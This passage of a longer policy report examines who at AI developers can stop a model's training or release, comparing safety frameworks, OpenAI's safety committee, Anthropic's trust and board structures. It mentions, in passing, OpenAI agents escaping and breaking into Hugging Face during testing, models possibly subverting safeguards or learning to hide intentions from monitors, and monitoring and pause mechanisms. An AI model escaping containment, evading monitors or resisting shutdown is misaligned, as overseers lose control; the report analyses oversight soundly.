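The letter is better evidence than a resignation that some people still building the models are concerned about speed. It also fits Gan's model, in which each company would prefer to move more slowly if the others had to do the same. Some signers had considerable influence over their companies' plans, yet they asked for government help instead of promising to slow down alone.

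Signing did not commit anyone to a particular delay. Axios noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases but neither was stopping. This is consistent with sincerely wanting a common slowdown.

### Who is free to speak

People who disagree with a company's decision have more reason to write about it than people who think the process worked. If a safety team persuades executives to delay a model, its members may have no reason to resign, and secrecy may stop them from describing what they prevented. Testimony therefore probably overrepresents failed objections, although employees who keep quiet about theirs to protect their jobs have the opposite effect.

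Contracts can also keep people quiet. In 2024 seven former and four current OpenAI employees signed a public letter, most of them anonymously. Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record* reports that they asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise an employer, and to let staff raise concerns with the board anonymously. OpenAI answered that it had spent more than six months aligning GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. Companies rarely disclose the time between training and release, but OpenAI gave this figure in its own defence and did not say how much of that time it spent on testing.

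Secrecy limits what employees know, even those willing to talk. French-Owen could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on, and OpenAI restricted access to parts of its internal messaging system. An engineer there might describe the pace of one launch accurately but know little about how the company tested its most dangerous model.

Testimony is more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interest or when people on opposite sides agree. French-Owen liked OpenAI and still described intense pressure to launch. The three dismissed researchers had reason to criticise the company, but they wrote that until their last weeks it had let them raise concerns and disagree openly. OpenAI says the same about its culture. On that evidence, people at OpenAI could debate safety openly for much of this period. But being able to object did not give them the power to stop a test, as the two employees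 who asked for more monitoring found.

Outside evaluators who work inside a company could provide evidence that depends less on which employees have quit. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems and offices, though not to the designs of its models. OpenAI tried a similar arrangement with METR and Redwood Research. According to The Wall Street Journal, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

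## The written release rules of each developer

A company's safety framework largely determines whether anyone there has written authority to stop a test or a release. METR introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published theirs.

### What the frameworks have in common

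METR compared the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All of them describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, and eleven cover protecting model weights from theft. Nine state conditions for halting a release and eight state conditions for halting development, but only six do both. METR found no condition that would require Amazon, xAI or the South Korean company Naver to stop developing a model they judged too dangerous to release.

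The same month, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) checked, among other things, whether each company has an executive dedicated to managing risk. The table combines the two comparisons.

| Developer and document | What triggers stronger safeguards | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development | Dedicated risk executive |
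|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research | Yes | Yes, but weakened in version 3.0 | Yes, in detail |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment | Yes | Yes | No |
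| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Ability to help carry out a catastrophic hacking, chemical or biological attack | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | A rating from low to critical for weapons, hacking and autonomy | Yes | Yes | A related role, without detail |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Numerical thresholds for malicious use and loss of control | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese developers | No framework among the twelve | – | – | – |

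The documents are much vaguer about who decides. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" even for serious steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. xAI says it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures. OpenAI is more specific, naming both the group that makes recommendations and the person who decides.

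Google also has an "early warning alert" for models that are approaching a Critical Capability Level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for hacking without reaching the level itself. Google wrote that later revisions might reach it within months, and that it had sped up its work on safeguards. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) welcomed the disclosure but objected that Google alone had decided where to put the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next. They want governments, universities and civil society to help set thresholds, with a safety margin for what tests miss.

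DeepSeek and Moonshot AI could be reviewing their models without publishing their rules, so the missing Chinese frameworks do not show that they release models unchecked. But outsiders have no published promise to hold them to, and both companies publish their models' weights. Written guidance does exist in China. Ziosi and colleagues list a 2025 framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI among the independent proposals for managing the risks of advanced AI, but a proposal does not bind other developers.

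### From a test result to OpenAI's decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat without human help when connected to the right equipment |
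| Hacking | It automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | It helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | It fully automates AI research, for example by speeding up progress to five times the 2024 rate for several months |

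OpenAI first decides whether a planned deployment needs review. Every frontier model it plans to release needs one, as does any agent used only inside the company that is a substantial advance in ability. Publishing the weights of an existing model or adding a major feature can also require a new review. When OpenAI adapts a model that is below the High threshold, the new version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the framework applies.

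Staff then run automated tests. OpenAI chooses a score for each test in advance, and a model that reaches it may have crossed a threshold. Staff test a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests and give it the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could do with it. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, the tests should allow for attackers who retrain the model. OpenAI treats even a thorough test as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because people may later find better ways to use it.

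The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that it needs a "deep dive", such as an expert study or an outside evaluation. The group weighs all the evidence together, so a test score alone does not decide the outcome. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI combined test results with expert assessments before concluding that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached that conclusion the night before it published the news.

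If the model has crossed a threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways severe harm could happen, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a narrower release. OpenAI tells the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

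OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final go/no-go decision and can accept any remaining risk. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair and can decide without it. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". The group therefore has no stop authority by Rosenbacke and colleagues' definition. The board can reverse the chief executive's decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports.

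In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, a release needs one approval, however many people contribute to the reports. Those reports may improve the chief executive's judgement, but they don't protect the company if the chief executive is determined to launch. The framework also sets no minimum time for the group to read them.

More frequent releases have already changed safety review. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was deploying better models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up. It made automated tests the routine check and kept deep dives for validating those tests or answering open questions. This is a sensible way to handle frequent small updates, but a faster schedule makes the review depend more on automated tests, which may miss dangers they weren't designed to find.

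*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique, says the 2025 version is clearer than the previous one and better for including the danger from misaligned models inside the company. But the critique objects that OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because the framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

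The rules for internal use are also uneven. The framework requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment of a model with High ability in hacking. For High ability in AI self-improvement, the table of thresholds requires only security controls, although a model that speeds up research would do most of its work inside the company. Elsewhere, the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" when a model reaches High in any of the three areas.

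### A Critical model under the old framework

If a model reached Critical, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The 2025 document contains no such standard. Its detailed examples are for High, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was preparing a new version of its framework. Its announcement two weeks later that it had rated Astra Critical still linked to the 2025 framework. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that in November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. GPT-6 Cyber is a hacking model that OpenAI also rated Critical. OpenAI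 does not appear to have published the new version of the framework by early December.

This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. Its September post about Astra includes a section on the safeguards that Critical capabilities require, so OpenAI may have specified its standard there. But OpenAI can write a launch post for one model without following its process for changing the framework, in which the Safety Advisory Group reviews each change and makes a recommendation.

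According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20 percent more computing power. Such safety measures compete with research and customers for hardware, which is an assumption in Gan's model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes further release gates. A model now starts in research, in isolated environments, and needs one safety review before internal deployment and another before external deployment. These gates cover the period before public release better than the 2025 framework did. The Safety Advisory Group's role is less definite, however, since OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the group.

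OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. It covers external deployment, and internal deployment in some cases where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and went beyond what the law required.

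An outsider who wants to know OpenAI's current rules therefore has to combine the 2025 framework, the legal document and several posts written after the Hugging Face break-in. Where they differ, it is hard to tell which one applies.

### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's most far-reaching proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, as in the aviation and nuclear industries. The paper calls that standard an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict.

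The documentation would cover three kinds of protection: training that avoids rewarding bad behaviour (for example, by repairing tasks that a model can cheat on), isolation of the model from outside systems, and live monitoring of what it does. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the automated graders that reward the model should not see its reasoning. Otherwise, training could teach the model to hide its intentions from the people monitoring it.

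Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press account of the guidelines, describes the review:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another staff member writes a "dissent report", which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head of research or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
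4. During training, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.
5. If someone finds a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The vetoes would be a significant change from the Preparedness Framework, under which the safety group can only make recommendations. If three reviewers each wrongly approve a dangerous run 10 percent of the time, judge independently, and approval must be unanimous, a dangerous run gets through 0.1 percent of the time. If they instead rely on the same safety case and vote alike in half of all cases, the figure rises to about 5 percent. The dissent report helps with this by giving the reviewers a second source of evidence, but it can't remove an incentive that all three share, such as a launch date.

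The automatic pause may matter more than the vetoes. An employee worried about a run normally has to persuade someone to stop it, as the two who asked OpenAI for more monitoring tried to do. Under this rule, the run stops unless someone answers the alert. The rule works only if the monitoring system raises an alert, and a person could still acknowledge one without understanding it, just as OpenAI's engineers at first did not understand the unauthorised traffic they saw.

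Bu reports that whoever leads a run would be directly responsible for its safety case, and that OpenAI would consider this in performance reviews. That gives the people who want the run to continue a personal reason to take the review seriously. It could also give them a reason to play down problems, so it matters whether the dissent report's author can speak freely.

OpenAI acknowledged that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. It was still putting them into practice and working on a framework to codify them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he was unsure the plan would be enough, but thought full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of existing practice.

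### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and on Risk Reports.

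Anthropic eased its safety restrictions mainly because of competition. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Critics saw it as the end of an experiment in self-restraint, and Transformer, an AI policy publication, headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses*.

In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone lowers the chance of catastrophe but achieves much less than a common rule would. That gap is a serious argument against promising to stop regardless of what others do, but the model does not support the claim that pausing alone is pointless.

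A promise to pause only with a significant lead does not apply when a rival is close behind, which is when developers cut safety most in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Three or four companies at a similar level could therefore all conclude that none of them has to stop. The company making the promise also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when its safeguards are inadequate, but it can still choose to pause. In November 2026 it announced a six-week delay to the first stage of training for new advanced models, and said that no safety incident had prompted it. Outsiders, however, can no longer cite a written rule that requires Anthropic to pause.

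### Relaxing safeguards when a rival does

OpenAI's framework also has a clause about competitors, but it covers safeguards rather than pauses. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

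The reasoning resembles Commey's model of withholding, because strict protections delay few attackers when they can already use a rival's unprotected model. The clause also stops two companies from undercutting each other without limit. If OpenAI's protections rate 80 on some scale and a careless rival's rate 40, OpenAI can lower its own to 41 but not to 39.

The least careful developer could still lead the others to lower their standards towards its own. Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could allow standards across the industry to weaken together. The argument also applies only to misuse by people who can switch to the rival's model, and not to a model that escapes its developer's control, because one company's unsafe model doesn't make another's safer. The clause makes no exception for loss of control, although a careful reading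 of the condition on overall risk might rule out using the clause in that case.

Some thresholds are less subject to this pressure because they use a baseline that a rival's release doesn't change. OpenAI compares the help its models give with biological and chemical weapons to the tools available in 2021, and Google measures additional harm against a world without generative AI. Meta instead asks how far its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so the same model could look less dangerous once others offer the same help.

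A common rule would make these clauses less necessary. On 1 December 2026 the Greek outlet InfoCom reported a proposal for shared standards by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of ability. OpenAI argued that this would let companies keep advancing without putting the more careful ones at a disadvantage. It complained that it had paused training, which hurt its competitive position, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

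OpenAI wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. To pass the first level, a company would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

Perplexity is currently a weak basis for a shared rule. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that labs' figures are hard to compare and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, which outsiders can't check. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the levels. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body for early 2027, according to Mowshowitz, but a body run by the companies would not meet Newman and colleagues'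 demand for independent control.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI tried to measure how much each of the twelve frameworks commits its company to. They scored every company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

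They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best mark any of the twelve received on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, at 55 percentage points. A company can appoint a risk executive or give its auditors a role without a scientific breakthrough, and other industries have done both for decades. Yet the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. In risk analysis, by contrast, researchers have yet to develop some of the methods, and even the imaginary company scored only 39 percent.

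A go/no-go rule should let an outsider predict what a company will do when a test gives a bad result. Stelling and colleagues also found the commitments too vague for that. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it will accept, and most use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable meaning. Some companies weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification.

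METR's comparison looks more favourable than the governance scores because it covers whether a framework includes any form of accountability, which METR found in all twelve. The governance scores measure how much accountability there is, so a sentence about board oversight is enough for METR's comparison but adds little to a governance score.

Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not whether it was a good one, and they concede that the scoring involves judgement. Their benchmark comes from an earlier paper by Siméon Campos, one of their co-authors, and others. Different weights could change the ranking. The top score belongs to a policy that Anthropic has since replaced with version 3.0. Stelling and colleagues suggest that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and that the frameworks currently work better for a company's own planning than for helping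 outsiders hold it to account.

### Evidence that developers follow their rules

A company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework's score suggests. Most of the evidence about what developers do in practice comes from the developers themselves. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, its results and its reasons for each major deployment, but it may shorten or redact them. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and can report suspected breaches. Outside evaluators take part when OpenAI decides that a model warrants it and testing is "available and feasible".

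California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and sets fines of up to 1 million dollars for each violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. Vague wording protects a company because it is hard to show that the company failed to do something it only said it might consider. A promise that appears in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework but not in its legal document may have no legal force.

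California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as alleging that the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A court would have to weigh internal records the public has not seen.

Outside assessors may produce evidence sooner. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months and will test specific claims, such as that no model has tried to subvert its safeguards during internal use. This work could help check a safety case against training data and records instead of the company's summary of them.

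In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

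## Who has the legal power to stop a release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive makes the final decision on a release. Most other frameworks leave this unclear. The chief executive answers to a board of directors, who answer to whoever can elect or remove them. But the power to replace a board may do little to stop a launch planned for next week, so it also matters whether anyone besides the chief executive can block the release of a particular model.

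### OpenAI's foundation and its company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The business is run by a separate public benefit corporation, a company that can make a profit but must also pursue a stated public purpose. Sam Altman is its chief executive. The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, that lets it appoint and remove the company's directors however small its financial stake becomes.

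OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, after long negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have legal powers over nonprofits. Each agreed not to object in return for conditions. The most detailed text is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), whose main conditions on safety are:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' profits.
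- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair may not be a director of the company. The chair can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- The Foundation must tell the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.
- The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint the company's directors.

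A San Francisco court would settle any dispute about these terms, and neither side can end the agreement alone. That makes them harder to drop than a promise in a safety framework, which a company can rewrite. The notice periods give the attorney general time to object, but the memorandum does not itself require the state's consent.

### Whether the safety committee can block a release

Public descriptions of the power of OpenAI's safety committee differ. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the committee can halt a release it finds unsafe. But in the same article, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, says it can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". If the committee can only request a delay, the company can refuse.

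Under the memorandum, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The Foundation and the company also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the power to halt in almost the same words. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the committee would have the right to halt releases.

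The committee can block a release. If OpenAI went ahead anyway, it would break a contract with the shareholder that appoints its board, and California could sue it. The chief executive's decision under the Preparedness Framework is therefore final only if the committee does not intervene.

When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May of that year, Altman was a member and the committee could only make recommendations to the board. That September, OpenAI made it independent and let it delay a release until the model met safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. Kolter told O'Brien that the 2025 agreements mostly confirmed authority the committee already had. The agreements did make it harder for OpenAI to take that authority away.

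It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run or internal deployment. Its power to halt explicitly covers only releases. Its approval right covers safety practices in "model development and deployment", which could include training. But the contract is not public, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its decisions at each stage of development "may be" overseen by the committee, so it is unclear whether this oversight is required.

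This gap matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, before any release. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the break-in. But Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether anyone had told the committee about the agents' earlier escapes.

### How independent the committee is

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, he testified that the committee had twice made a formal request for a delay. Its questions to the company before a final review had also held up other releases. He said the company had not pushed back. He did not say which models the committee delayed or for how long. Because the company complied, nobody has seen what happens when the company refuses.

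Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not also a director of the company. In November 2025, the other three members of his committee served on both boards. They must ignore profits when they decide on safety, and they must take yearly training in these duties, but the rest of the time they oversee a business that competes for customers. The overlap also weakens the Foundation's power to remove the company's directors, because most of the people who hold that power are company directors themselves.

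The committee may lack the means to check what the company tells it. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them. If the committee relies on the company's own reports, it is likely to miss problems the company missed. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark doesn't prove that he dismisses the Foundation's oversight.

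Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 addressed some of these weaknesses. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join its board and the Safety and Security Committee, but would attend meetings of the company's board only as a non-voting observer. His appointment appears to meet another condition of the 2025 agreements, which gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who serves only the Foundation. Christiano kept his government post and said he would recuse himself there from all model evaluations and anything concerning OpenAI.

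In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He called these figures subjective and said that his joining did not endorse OpenAI's practices. He brings the committee technical knowledge and a reason to use its power, but he has one vote on it and cannot do the work of a staff.

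### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit used their strongest power on 17 November 2023, before either the committee or the present company existed. Four of the six dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, who was removed as chair and resigned the same day. The four had the legal right to do this because the nonprofit controlled the business, and neither the staff nor Microsoft, its largest investor, had a vote.

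But the directors could not make anyone stay. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal. Many employees also stood to lose money because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

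Helen Toner, an AI safety researcher, was one of those three. She has since said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors learned from Twitter that the company had launched ChatGPT. Courthouse News reported that jurors in the Musk trial watched a recorded deposition in which she called the nonprofit's original mission "deeply related" to safety. A former safety employee and an expert on nonprofits appeared the same day. According to Piedmont Exedra, all three witnesses suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

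OpenAI gives a different account. After Altman's return, its new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. At the trial, Altman described himself as an "honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). The jury sided with him, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). But Musk's lawsuit was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle who was right in 2023.

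The two accounts are partly compatible. A board that cannot rely on what it hears about safety has lost trust in its chief executive and also has a safety problem, even if it is not worried about any particular product.

The episode is better evidence about dismissing a popular leader than about holding back a model. A few weeks' delay harms employees much less than losing their chief executive and perhaps the value of their shares, which may be why Kolter's committee met no resistance. A year-long halt to the company's main model could provoke the same threats as in 2023. But some staff might now side with the committee, since 394 OpenAI employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026.

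### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no nonprofit controls it. Two special shares carry most of the power between them, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which cites the revised prospectus for a stock-market listing planned for November 2026.

| Share | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Class T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with up to five independent trustees | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
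| Class F | A company that belongs to the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general shareholder matters |
| Class A | Everyone else, including public investors, and the founders' ordinary shares | The other 49.9% |

The Trust exists to stop Anthropic from focusing only on profit, and its trustees are meant to have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. But it does not manage the company, and the published terms give it no power to hold back a model. It could appoint directors who would order the company to hold back a model and dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, if he refused. That might change the company's course over months, but it would be a slow way to stop a launch.

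Even that influence may depend on the founders. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. He expects the Trust to run Anthropic only once enough founders have left, and sees it as a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. If he is right, the trustees could choose a new board against the founders' wishes but might not be able to keep it in place, a problem similar to the one OpenAI's directors had in 2023.

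Anthropic's public shareholders cannot force or prevent a release. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concludes that they will have "zero voice" in how the company is run. They can vote, but the founders' share is enough to outvote them even if they all vote the same way. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so four founders can decide if a simple majority is enough.

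This concentration of power could help or harm safety. Investors were expected to put about 100 billion dollars into Anthropic, and they may dislike a delay that reduces revenue. Founders whom nobody can outvote can accept that loss. But they also have a financial interest, since each holds more than 240 million ordinary shares, counting some options.

Anthropic's directors balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, while OpenAI's directors must leave financial interests out of safety decisions. OpenAI's rule is stricter, but outsiders rarely see the reasons behind a board's decision, so they would struggle to tell whether the directors had followed it.

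### Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta, where he is also chief executive. Both companies have a class of shares with ten votes each instead of one. If one person owns all the ten-vote shares and all other shares carry one vote, that person can outvote everyone else with just over 9 percent of the shares.

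Mark Zuckerberg cannot lose his job at Meta unless he votes for it or gives up control of the company. Larry Page and Sergey Brin can replace the board that oversees Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, so either man could lose his job against his will. xAI now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, where Elon Musk is chief executive and controls most of the votes.

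Each Microsoft share carries one vote, and no single owner controls the company. Its directors could dismiss the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and shareholders could replace the directors. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that forbids its own AI models to resist correction or shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the rule but observe that it governs the model and does not settle who may decide to shut it down.

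None of these four companies appears to have published a rule that lets a safety body overrule the chief executive on a release. Each has staff who review models, and a board can always give its chief executive an order. But a board can only step in if it knows about the problem, and at Meta and xAI the directors depend on the chief executive for their seats.

### A name, a date, a number and a stop

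*Who Can Say No?*, a paper by Rosenbacke and colleagues, proposes a test for any company that says someone can stop a model. The company should publish four things: a named person who owns the decision, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that others can check, and details of a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has done so, the company should admit it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish any reply that lacks one of the four as a non-answer.

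| Requirement | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| A named person | Zico Kolter is chair, but the committee decides | None with power over a release |
| A date | September 2024, confirmed in October 2025 | Terms set out in the 2026 prospectus |
| A number | Two formal requests for delay by May 2026 | None known |
| A stop used or tested | Delays, according to Kolter; no known independent test | None known |

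OpenAI's committee comes closest to passing, largely because Kolter testified under oath in a lawsuit. In November 2025 he had declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. The four companies with no published authority to stop a release fall further short than OpenAI or Anthropic.

A company's decision to hold back its own model is different from a stop imposed by its overseers. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained why in a statement to the press. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to the company and does not mention the committee. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's managers will sometimes stop a release, but not that anyone could have forced them to stop it.

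Rosenbacke and colleagues want one named person to be responsible for the decision so that a committee can't hide who made it. They would have reviewers judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time, not how it turned out. But they admit that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend. Recording how each committee member voted would meet most of their concern without putting all the blame on the chair.

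Their test also has a commercial side, since three of them disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. That is a reason to be careful with their claim, made without data, that companies which answer first will win customers. The test is easy to apply and does not depend on that claim.

### A safety committee required by law

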